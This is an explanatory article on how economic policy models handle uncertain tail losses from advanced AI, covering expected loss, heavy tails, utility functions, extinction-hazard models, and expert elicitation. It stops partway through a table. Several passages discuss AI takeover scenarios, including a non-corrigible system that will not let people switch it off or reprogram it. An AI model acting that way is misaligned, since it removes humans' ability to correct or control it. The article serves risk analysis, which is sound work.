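# Modelling uncertain tail losses from advanced AI in economic policy models

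## What a tail loss is and why the average is hard to know

A tail loss is a loss far larger than the typical one, with a low or unknown probability. The name comes from the graph of a probability distribution, where rare and extreme outcomes lie in the thin strip at the far end. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, cites estimates that Covid-19, a tail loss, cost the United States about $20 trillion, compared with tens of billions for the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage. With advanced AI, the tail losses under discussion include pandemics that terrorists start with a model's help, attacks that take down power grids, and AI systems that humans can no longer control. AI has caused no loss on that scale. Economists evaluating AI policy still need to estimate these losses, because leaving them out treats them as zero.

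### What a policy model does with the figure

US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson, a Harvard specialist in cost-benefit analysis. The UK government's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) has officials weigh the effects of a proposal that they can express in money, those they cannot, and, separately, the proposal's risk and uncertainty.

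The core of the exercise is comparing a rule's cost with the harm it avoids. Suppose a safety rule for AI developers costs 0.5% of a year's consumption (the goods and services that people use). The rule is worth having if the loss without it exceeds the loss with it by more than 0.5% of consumption. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) builds the same comparison into a small model. A representative person divides income between consumption and spending that lowers the chance of extinction, and increases the safety spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the safety it would buy.

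The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* already includes 1.0% for catastrophic risk in the 3.5% annual discount rate that officials use in policy appraisals. This 1.0% makes all later costs and benefits count for less. It covers risks, such as natural disasters, that have no direct connection with the policy under appraisal, so officials cannot use it to work out what a rule that prevents a catastrophe is worth.

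### A three-outcome example

A very small model can show the difficulty. Consumption is 1 if nothing goes wrong, and AI can have one of three effects on it.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss of consumption | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 94% | 0% | 0 |
| Moderate loss | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points |
| Tail loss | 1% | 90% | 0.9 points |

The second and third columns together form a damage distribution, which assigns a probability to each size of loss. The expected loss is the average of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability, so here it is 0.05 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 1.4%. None of the possible losses in this model equals 1.4%. The most likely loss is zero, and nearly two thirds of the average comes from the 90% loss, which has a 1% probability.

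The expected loss therefore depends heavily on the probability of the tail loss, which is the number with the least evidence behind it. If the moderate loss and its probability stay the same, the expected loss is 0.59% when the tail probability is 0.1% and 3.2% when it is 3%. Suppose the rule that costs 0.5% halves the probability of both kinds of loss. The rule passes if the tail probability is 1%, because it avoids an expected loss of 0.7%, but fails if the tail probability is 0.1%, because it then avoids only about 0.3%.

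Waiting for data does not help much. If the table's probabilities applied independently to each year, there would be a 90% chance of no tail loss in ten years and a 61% chance of none in fifty. An analyst who averaged the outcomes over such a period would get roughly 0.5%. After ten years without a tail loss, a statistician could reject, at the usual 95% confidence level, only annual probabilities above about 26%, so 10%, 1% and 0.01% would all remain consistent with the data.

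### Heavy tails

Actual losses come in every size, so what matters is how fast the probabilities fall as the losses grow. In a heavy tail they fall so slowly that rare events dominate the average. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares two curves for the rise in global temperature, T. In the thin-tailed one, an exponential distribution, the chance of a rise of at least t degrees is

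P(T ≥ t) = e^(−0.5t)

and in the heavy-tailed one, a Pareto distribution, it is

P(T ≥ t) = (1 + t)^(−4/3).

Both curves give about a 10% chance of a rise of 4.5ºC or more. The chance of 20ºC or more is 0.0045% with the thin tail and 1.7% with the heavy tail, nearly 400 times as high. The heavy-tailed curve gives a lower chance of a rise above 2ºC (23% against 37%), but its average is higher (3ºC against 2ºC) because very large rises are more likely.

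The 4/3 in the second formula is the tail index, which measures how fast a heavy tail thins out. If the index is one or less, the average is infinite unless the model has a loss cap, the largest loss it allows. Losses counted as a share of consumption can't exceed 100%, but losses counted in dollars have no cap unless the analyst sets one. Pindyck knew of no data that would settle which curve was right for temperature. Curves that agree over the observed range can differ enormously beyond it, and the expected loss depends on that unobserved part.

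### How bad a loss is

A 90% loss of consumption is more than nine times as bad as a 10% loss, since people who have almost nothing left value each remaining unit more. Economists capture this with a utility function, which converts consumption C into a measure of welfare. The most common one has constant relative risk aversion:

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η)

With constant relative risk aversion, the utility of consumption C is C^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of C when η is exactly 1. Relative risk aversion, η, measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer, and "constant" means that η is the same at every level of consumption. The value of one more unit is C^(−η), so with η = 2 a person whose consumption has halved values that unit four times as much as before, and a person left with a tenth values it a hundred times as much. Jones uses 2, and Pindyck gives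 1.5 to 4 as the range in macroeconomics and finance.

With a utility function in hand, an analyst can work out the certainty-equivalent loss, which is the sure loss that a decision-maker would find exactly as bad as the uncertain one. Take a coin toss between losing nothing and losing half of consumption. With η = 2, utility is −1 if the coin lands well and −2 if it lands badly, so it averages −1.5. A sure consumption of two thirds gives the same −1.5. The certainty-equivalent loss is therefore 33.3%, though the expected loss is only 25%, and the difference of 8.3 points is the risk premium. (For the three-outcome example the same method gives about 8.7%, some six times the expected loss.)

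Consumption is too narrow a measure when people may die, so officials use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. If each of 1,000 people would pay $14,200 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. This is the current official US figure, from the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with values updated to 2025). The method values small reductions in risk and does not put a market price on any particular person, as the economist and politician Andrew Leigh points out in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

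### Risk, ambiguity and unforeseen events

The probabilities so far have simply been assumed. How much an analyst knows about them matters as much as their size, but the everyday word "risk" doesn't distinguish the two. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that economists sometimes use the word to mean variability, while safety engineers use it to mean the probability of an event together with its consequences. One engineering scheme divides risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, and an analyst can be ignorant of any of the three.

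Analysts face risk in the strict sense when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Roulette fits this definition exactly, and car insurance comes close.

Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. The possible outcomes are known, but competent people disagree about the odds or decline to give any. Early nuclear power had this problem. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers put the frequency of serious accidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time put it at 1 in 20,000, a fiftyfold gap. If two experts disagreed as widely about the tail probability in the three-outcome example, with one putting it at 1% and the other at 0.02%, the expected loss would be 1.4% under the first estimate and about 0.5% under the second.

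Unforeseen events are events that nobody has listed, so they have no assigned probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from ambiguity, because better probability estimates cannot account for an outcome that is missing from the list. It sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined and those that "God alone knows". The table above has no row for the last group. Since its probabilities add up to 100%, any catastrophe that nobody has thought of is implicitly counted in the 94% labelled "no loss".

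Harms from a new drug are easier to estimate than tail losses from advanced AI. Regulators may not know how often the drug damages the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and trials can provide enough cases to estimate the rate. Carpenter and colleagues argue that climate risk, too, has defined quantities to measure, such as temperature and sea level. They also point out that medicine needed over a century to build the vocabulary and reporting systems that make its harms countable.

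Advanced AI involves all three conditions at once. The routine failures of chatbots, such as invented facts, are frequent enough that insurers can begin to treat them as ordinary risk. The catastrophes that people have imagined involve wide ambiguity. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The size of the loss is almost as uncertain as its probability. For a scenario with decades of economic dislocation, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a figure of $16.7 trillion from the first three years of the Great Depression, which it calls "likely an extremely conservative estimate". For a scenario in which almost everyone dies, it uses an older estimate of $600 trillion for human extinction. Both figures are analogies that nobody can check against an AI catastrophe. There may also be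 harms that nobody has described, because users keep finding new things to do with a general-purpose system, and a capable system may find routes to its goal that its developers never considered. No list of dangers can therefore be assumed complete.

### What small incidents can and cannot tell

The record of AI harm is encouraging on one reading. Trout and colleagues report that an index of misuse and harmful output roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of the systems grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues add that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions.

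Over the same years, the largest single losses seem to have grown. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, blaming false statements in Google's AI search results for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families were also bringing wrongful-death suits against AI companies. If incidents become 80% rarer but the average one becomes more than five times as costly, the expected loss per unit of use rises.

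This second trend is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on only a handful of lawsuits, and when the number of incidents doubles every year, the worst of them will tend to be worse even if the underlying distribution has not changed. The first trend is also less reassuring than it looks, because neither a falling number of refund disputes nor a rising cost of court cases is much evidence about a loss a million times larger, which would probably come about in some other way. Carpenter and colleagues call the mistake of treating the worst event in memory as the worst that can happen the "Lucretius problem", a name they take from the writer Nassim Taleb.

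Even a long record of incidents helps only if the thing recorded stays roughly the same. The nuclear insurers are the best evidence that sparse data can be useful. They had very little, and a later study found their estimate of 1 in 400 to be of the right order of magnitude. But reactors change slowly, while Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an AI agent can complete unaided doubles about every four months. An AI incident from two years ago therefore involved a very different kind of system from the one whose risks the analyst wants to estimate.

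### The question that follows

Economists first worked out this debate for climate change and rare economic disasters. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, attributed the problem to the difficulty of learning about extreme outcomes "from finite data alone". His *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) argued that the tails stay fat even after an analyst has learned from the data, and that in some models this is enough to overwhelm the usual cost-benefit analysis. Pindyck agreed that extreme outcomes are central to climate policy but denied that a fat tail alone determines how much to spend. Leigh cites a related result from work by Ian Martin and Pindyck, in which disasters reduce welfare far more than the expected loss of consumption suggests, especially when the value of lost lives is included. Much of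 the mathematics carries over to AI, but most of the measurements that constrain it in climate science do not.

The three-outcome example has an expected loss of 1.4%. A policymaker could use that figure, or there could be grounds for a higher or lower one. Reasons to go higher include the risk premium, the possibility that 1% is too low for the tail, and whatever is missing from the table. One reason to go lower is that the 1% may rest on a frightening story that nobody has examined step by step. Carpenter and colleagues expect that spelling out such stories in detail would restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency.

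## Choosing how the loss enters the model

The tail loss in the three-outcome example happens once or never, takes 90% of consumption, and stays the same size whatever people do with AI. A modeller could instead assume that the danger returns each year, that it grows as people rely more on AI, or that no one survives. These choices can change the result more than the probability of the loss does.

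Models of extinction mostly share one formula for welfare:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · S(t) · u(C(t)) dt, from t = 0 onwards

Here u(C(t)) is the utility of consumption in year t, ρ is the rate at which the modeller discounts the future, and S(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive. An extinction risk lowers S(t), while a loss that people survive lowers C(t).

| Form | Equation | When it fits | What it leaves out |
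|---|---|---|---|
| One-time extinction risk, p | S(t) = 1 − p | A single decision, such as switching on a system that is either safe or not | Danger that comes later; the option of waiting |
| Constant hazard, δ | S(t) = e^(−δt) | Danger that lasts as long as the systems run | Improvements in safety; growth in capability |
| Rising hazard, δ(t) | S(t) = e^(−∫δ(s)ds) | Danger that grows with use or capability | Efforts to reduce it, unless δ(t) has a term for them |
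| Partial loss, L, with probability q | C becomes (1 − L)C | Blackouts, financial crises, most pandemics | Deaths, unless the modeller values them separately |

### One-time risk against recurring hazard

Suppose two analysts both put the risk of extinction from AI at 1%. One means a 1% chance that the first very capable system kills everyone when its developers switch it on, with no risk afterwards. The other means a constant hazard of 1% a year. Over 50 years, the first analyst's probability of extinction is still 1%, while the second's is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 50), or about 39%. Hazards that change over time widen the range of results further.

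| Probability of extinction within | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time risk of 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Constant hazard of 1% a year | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| Hazard that starts at zero and rises by 0.04 points a year | 2% | 39% | 86% |
| Hazard that starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years | 7% | 13% | 13% |

Discounting narrows the gap between a one-time risk and a constant hazard but does not close it. If utility is constant and ρ is 3%, a one-time risk of 1% lowers welfare by 1%. A constant hazard δ of 1% a year acts like an addition to the discount rate and lowers welfare by δ/(ρ + δ), which is 25%. A constant hazard would have to be 0.02% a year to add up to a 1% risk over 50 years.

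There are serious arguments for modelling the loss as a one-time risk and for modelling it as a continuing one. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that developers have to get a powerful system's goals right at the first critical attempt, because once it controls the important decisions it will not let people switch it off or reprogram it. This suggests a one-time risk. But they also argue that a system with good goals at the start may go wrong decades later, and criminals can misuse a capable model for as long as they have access to one.

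Because developers keep releasing new models, the total risk depends on how the risks from successive generations are related. If each of twenty generations carried an independent 1% risk, the total would be 18%. If the danger instead depends on one unknown fact that all twenty share, such as whether a training method works, surviving the first generation is evidence that the other nineteen are safe, and the total could stay close to 1%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so an analyst should at least state what period a probability covers and what the model assumes happens afterwards.

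### How long to run a dangerous technology

The best-known AI model of this kind comes from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. (His later model of safety spending also uses a one-time risk.) While AI runs, consumption grows at rate g and humanity faces a hazard of δ a year. After T years of use, the probability of survival is e^(−δT) and the survivors consume c = c₀e^(gT) for ever. The model is static, in that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once when a planner picks T. Expected welfare for N people is

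EU(T) = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

N and ρ only scale the total, so they do not affect the best T. Taking logarithms, differentiating with respect to T and setting the result to zero gives

−δ + g · u′(c)c / u(c) = 0.

If v(c) stands for u(c)/(u′(c)c), the planner stops when

v(c) = g/δ.

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI brings growth of g and an expected loss of life worth δ·v(c), so the planner keeps using AI until the two are equal. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, a value of a statistical life of $10 million implies about $250,000 per year of life, which is about six times consumption per person of roughly $40,000.

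This model gives death a utility of zero, so being alive must have positive utility. Jones therefore adds a constant to the usual function, u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η), and picks ū so that v equals 6 at today's consumption, which he sets to 1. He assumes that AI brings 10% growth a year and tries hazards of 1% and 2%, which he describes as "completely made up".

With a 1% hazard, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs AI until v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches 10. Under log utility (η = 1), v(c) = 6 + ln c, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With η = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, so consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. With η = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a 2% chance of extinction.

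The contrast arises because log utility has no ceiling, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With η = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 at today's consumption (c = 1) and can never exceed 7. However much consumption grows, utility can rise by at most a sixth of its current level.

At a hazard of 2%, the ratio g/δ falls to 5, which is below today's value of life, so the planner never switches AI on, whatever η is. With log utility, doubling the hazard, which is an invented number, therefore changes the advice from using AI for forty years to not using it at all. The advice also depends on how much a person consumes. With η = 2, someone with half the average US consumption has a value of life, v, of 2.5 and would accept the 2% hazard that the average American refuses.

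Jones assumes that growth stops when AI use stops, which overstates the benefit of AI. Houlden (2024), in a forum post that extends the model, allows 2% growth in the years without AI and spreads the danger over time. In a case where utility is nearly logarithmic, the optimal period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. The change is smaller where AI growth is so fast that 2% growth without AI makes little difference.

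### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

Jones's second model uses a one-time risk. Adopting AI kills everyone at once with probability p, and otherwise brings faster growth for ever and perhaps lower mortality. If U₀ is welfare without AI and U_AI is welfare with AI when nothing goes wrong, the planner adopts it as long as p is below the cut-off

p* = 1 − U₀/U_AI.

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives Jones's cut-offs for 10% growth and for a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

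| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, same mortality | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The row for η = 2 is easy to check by hand. With m for the mortality rate and a discount rate of 1% after allowing for births, welfare per person is

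U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g).

Without AI, welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. Growth of 10% shrinks the second term to 8.3 and raises welfare to 341.7, which gives the cut-off of 4.9%. Infinite growth can only remove the remaining 8.3, which raises the cut-off to 7.1%. Halving mortality alongside 10% growth increases the first term from 350 to 467 and raises the cut-off to 29%. Longer lives are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern years lived, and the ceiling on utility from consumption does not limit their value.

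A lower discount rate makes the cut-off depend more on whether AI reduces mortality, which may surprise people who care about the far future. When Jones lowers the rate by 1.45 percentage points in the singularity case with η = 2, the cut-off falls to 3.1% if mortality stays the same and rises to 91% if AI halves it.

The 91% figure is a reason to be wary of using the model for policy. It partly reflects the assumption of a constant birth rate, under which lower mortality makes the population grow faster permanently. To address this, Jones gives an example in which the number of births is fixed and lives last twice as long. The planner still accepts a risk of up to 50%, but only because this example also adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He concedes that many people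 would find the first much worse, which would lower the cut-offs.

A more practical objection is that the planner can only adopt AI now or never. If safety research could lower the risk first, the planner should compare adopting now with adopting later. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have shown that delay can be optimal when the harm is partly irreversible.

### Several routes to catastrophe

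Jones's p is a single number. Growiec and Prettner break it into four conditional probabilities:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the main decisions.
- p₃ is the probability that, after a takeover, its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
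- p₄ is the probability that a system whose goals are good at first is "non-corrigible", so that it will not change them when they later prove harmful.

Catastrophe can follow from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the total is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Values of 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 give almost the same total, 19.5%. But in the first case there is a 50% chance that transformative AI never arrives, while in the second it is certain to arrive and people have a 70% chance of staying in charge. The economic benefits at stake are very different, and a model that includes only the total misses this difference. Growiec and Prettner made up such values for illustration, and they know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

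The routes also differ in timing. A system indifferent to people brings S(t) to zero as soon as it takes over. A system whose goal omits a human need, such as fresh water, might leave S(t) at one until it has the technology to stop meeting that need. Pollution or other side effects of very fast growth would reduce S(t) gradually.

Growiec and Prettner then compare welfare with and without a takeover. Their baseline has growth of 30% a year after the takeover against 1.75% without it, a discount rate of 3% and η = 1.5. On these assumptions a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would develop transformative AI only under the following conditions:

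- If extinction is certain in the end, it comes no sooner than 196 years after the takeover.
- If the only danger is immediate extinction, its probability is below 0.28%.
- If there is a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction and a further danger after 50 years, the probability of the later one is below 1.2%.
- If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never develops it.

The cut-off for immediate extinction is extremely sensitive to η, falling from 45% with log utility (η = 1) to about 0.001% with η = 2. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026), a set of slides from two months earlier, used η = 2 as the baseline and reported the 0.001% figure. Lowering the baseline η by 0.5 then raised the headline cut-off more than two-hundredfold.

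The difference from Jones, whose cut-off at η = 2 is 4.9%, comes instead from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of subsistence, and their cut-offs can be reproduced only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at η = 1.5 and about 47,000 at η = 2, compared with 6 in Jones. Putting Jones's 6 into their baseline and changing nothing else raises the cut-off from 0.28% to about 16%. Their finding that almost no risk is acceptable therefore depends heavily on a value of life far above what people's actual choices support, but their scenario tree is still useful.

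They also estimate that, with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every later year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less drastic than it sounds, because the economy grows by 30% a year and seven years of growth make up for an eightfold cut.

### A hazard that grows with the economy

The result "never" comes from a particular equation for the hazard, and other equations are available. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, whose work Growiec and Prettner build on, used

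δ(t) = k · C(t)^ε · H(t)^(−β),

where H is what people spend on safety, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety spending lowers it. In their models people who notice the danger spend more on safety as they grow richer, so the hazard can rise for a while and then fall. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely if the hazard falls fast enough.

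Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that has locked in its goals and does nothing about the danger. They drop H and use the milder form

δ(t) = ε · ln C(t).

When consumption grows exponentially, this hazard rises linearly. If it starts from zero, humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is √(π/(2εg)). With ε = 0.001, that is 177 years at 5% growth but only 72 years at 30%. Because the hazard has no upper limit, extinction is eventually certain, which largely explains why the planner refuses.

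In their other version, the hazard approaches a ceiling, δ_max, as consumption grows. The baseline planner accepts a ceiling of about 0.009% a year, and a planner with log utility accepts 1.7%.

A rising hazard suits a danger that comes from scale, such as more autonomous systems running more of the infrastructure. Consumption is a poor measure of that scale. A country could double its consumption with narrow medical and industrial AI and face little extra danger, or recklessly build one dangerous system before consumption has changed at all. A hazard that depended on the capability or number of deployed systems would be closer to the mechanism, but modellers would have to estimate the relationship without data from past catastrophes.

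### Losses that people survive

Most of the AI harms that insurers and regulators deal with leave people alive and somewhat poorer. With probability q of losing a share L of consumption, expected utility is

EU = (1 − q) · u(C) + q · u((1 − L)C).

The modeller also has to specify how long the loss lasts. At a discount rate of 3%, the present value of a permanent 20% loss of consumption is more than thirty times that of a one-year loss of the same size. If such losses can recur, the equation needs a compound loss process, in which both the number of events and the size of each are random.

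If η is 1 or more, modelling extinction as a loss of L = 100% makes the result depend mainly on where the modeller caps the loss, because utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, with or without Jones's added constant. Jones avoids this by giving death a utility of zero instead of treating it as zero consumption.

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, a preliminary theoretical paper, gives an example in which the size of the loss depends on how people have used AI. Workers who hand their reasoning to AI build up "cognitive debt", which is work they could not reproduce or check unaided. When the AI fails, their output is

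y = k · G − κzb.

Here k is their own ability, G is whatever boost the failing AI still provides, b is the debt, z is the severity of the failure, and κ converts debt into lost output. The probability of a crisis also rises with debt. It equals 1 − e^(−λMΩ^γ), where Ω is the ratio of debt to ability across the economy, M is the concentration of the AI market, and λ and γ are parameters. Suppose λM is 0.1 and γ is 2. If debt doubles so that Ω goes from 0.5 to 1, the probability rises from 2.5% to 9.5%. The part of the loss that comes from debt also doubles, so its expected value is nearly eight times as large. An analyst who held either the probability or the size of the loss fixed would miss most of this increase.

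### No loss below a threshold

In all the forms so far, risk changes smoothly if it changes at all. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses a sudden jump. A parameter α, which might be computing power, autonomy or the strength of an attack, varies at random. Below a critical value α_c the system rests in a safe state, like a ball in a hollow. At α_c the hollow disappears and the ball rolls far away, to a state x(α). The loss is

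Y(α) = 0 if α < α_c

Y(α) = D(x(α)) if α ≥ α_c,

where D converts the new state into damage.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, and that the loss beyond it has a Pareto distribution starting at $10 billion. With a tail index of 1.5, the average loss after a crossing is $30 billion, so the expected loss is $0.6 billion. With an index of 1.1, the expected loss is $2.2 billion, and with an index of 1 or less it is infinite unless the loss is capped. In all three cases, every loss observed before the first crossing is zero, so the incident record contains no information about the tail index. A curve fitted to that record would predict zero losses indefinitely.

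The threshold alone does not make the tail heavy. If damage is proportional to how far α overshoots the threshold, and large overshoots are exponentially rare, the losses have a thin tail. Perrier gets a heavy tail by assuming either that α itself has a heavy-tailed distribution or that the new state tends to infinity near the threshold.

Perrier calls it a toy model, and it uses no data. It doesn't specify which measurable property of an AI system α represents, so nobody can yet locate α_c. A regulator can still infer from the model that a rule keeping systems well below α_c would limit the danger, even if nobody knows how bad the losses above it would be. The model has no loss below the threshold, so the probability of a catastrophe cannot exceed the probability of crossing it.

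### Catastrophes short of death

People could survive an AI catastrophe but permanently lose control of their political life, either to AI systems or to a small group that commands them. A model whose only states are "alive" and "extinct" cannot represent this outcome. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in their definition of doom, but their welfare formula gives it a value of zero, the same as death. Jones's model omits it. Utility in that model depends only on consumption and years of life, so an analyst who ran it unchanged would count disempowerment as a success if people stayed rich.

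A third outcome is easy to add. Let p_E be the probability of extinction, p_D the probability of lasting disempowerment, and U_D the welfare of people who live under it. The planner adopts AI if

(1 − p_E − p_D) · U_AI + p_D · U_D > U₀.

In Jones's figures for η = 2 with unchanged mortality, U₀ is 325 and U_AI is 341.7. With an assumed 1% probability of extinction and 10% probability of disempowerment, expected welfare is 338 if disempowered people are as well off as people in the good outcome, so the planner goes ahead. It falls to 304 if their lives are worth nothing, and the planner refuses. The planner is indifferent when welfare under disempowerment, U_D, is 209, or about 61% of welfare in the good outcome. The modeller therefore needs to know how much of life's value would remain after people lost political control, which can't be estimated from wages or the value of a statistical life.

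A different problem arises if a catastrophe leaves survivors poor. With η = 2, Jones's utility function turns negative when consumption falls below a seventh of today's US average, or about $5,700 a year, and survival is then worse than extinction in the model. Many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. The function is reasonable near the incomes where economists have measured the value of life, but a modeller who applies it to a ruined economy should set a floor or choose a different function.

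The size of the loss also depends on how long it lasts. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, which justifies treating the loss as permanent. Rule by a human group with AI's help might end, as dictatorships do. If it had a 2% chance of ending each year, the expected welfare loss would be half as large as if it were permanent, using the 2% effective discount rate in Jones's example.

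## Asking experts for probabilities and severities

Every model in the last section needs a probability of catastrophe, a hazard rate or a size of loss, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate these. Analysts therefore use elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. The nuclear industry has long relied on it for accidents that have hardly ever happened. The answers depend a good deal on how the analyst asks the question, so a modeller who borrows a figure needs to know how it was elicited.

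### From a question to an answer

A question that asks experts for a probability needs to specify the event, the time horizon and the policy scenario. If any of these is missing, two experts can give the same number and mean different things by it. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is therefore too vague to be worth answering. A usable version might be "If governments adopt no AI rules beyond those now in force, what is the probability that AI causes world consumption to fall by at least 10% in a single year between January 2027 and December 2031?"

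The analyst then has to find people who know both AI and the field in which the harm would occur, and there are few of them. Most have never had to put numbers on their beliefs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give their experts base rates, past cases, forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises. To test whether a reviewer would approve whatever they sent him, they also falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a draft model, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test covered only one expert and one model, but it takes little effort and more studies could copy it.

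The analyst can ask an expert for quantiles, such as the loss that has only a 5% chance of being exceeded, or can name several bands of loss and ask for the probability of each. The choice matters a lot for tail losses. Suppose an expert believes, as in the three-outcome example, that there is a 94% chance of no loss, a 5% chance of a 10% loss and a 1% chance of a 90% loss. Asked for the usual 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, the expert would truthfully answer 0, 0 and 10%, which omits the 90% loss that supplies nearly two thirds of the expected loss. Asked about bands, the same expert would give probabilities of 94%, 5% and 1%, which cover all three outcomes.

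Finally, the experts see one another's answers and reasons, discuss them, and estimate again. Some first-round disagreement comes only from confusion about definitions. A second round can clear that up, so the differences that remain are closer to real disagreement.

### Three protocols and overconfidence

Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The three best-known protocols deal with this in different ways.

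In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read a summary of the group's answers after each round. Anonymity keeps prominent or forceful experts from swaying the group. The method does little to correct overconfidence directly. Experts who see that others disagree may widen their ranges, but the method doesn't test whether those ranges are well calibrated, and the group can converge on a wrong answer.

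The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi with open discussion between two private rounds of estimates. For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two bounds. If an expert gives a range of $1 million to $5 million and is 60% sure of it, there is a 40% chance that the truth lies outside the range, and the analyst can fit a wider curve. Asking for estimates this way reduces experts' overconfidence but does not measure it.

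The mathematician Roger Cooke's method does measure it. Experts also answer "seed" questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and they do not. Suppose an expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for 20 of these. About two true answers should fall outside the 5–95 range. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If one answer falls below the range, one above it and nine on each side of the median, the score is 1. If four fall below and four above, with six on each side of the median, it is about 0.006. The expert's weight in the final answer is

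weight = calibration score × information score,

where the information score rewards narrow ranges, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all.

Cooke's method handles overconfidence best, but it needs seed questions that resemble the real one. An expert who is well calibrated about next year's phishing losses can still be poorly calibrated about a pandemic that a terrorist starts with an AI model's help. Scoring experts on their 5th and 95th percentiles also does not measure how well they judge a 1-in-1,000 event. The two large AI elicitations described next, one a Delphi and one an IDEA study, did not weight experts by performance.

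### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of experts conducted between September and November 2025. The survey recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The questions covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals, over the five years to late 2030. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34, for environmental harm, to 163.

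For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity under two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no AI-specific safeguards. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Each level has a separate description for each of ten areas of harm: injuries and deaths, infrastructure, property, money, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, people's rights, democracy and privacy.

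| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
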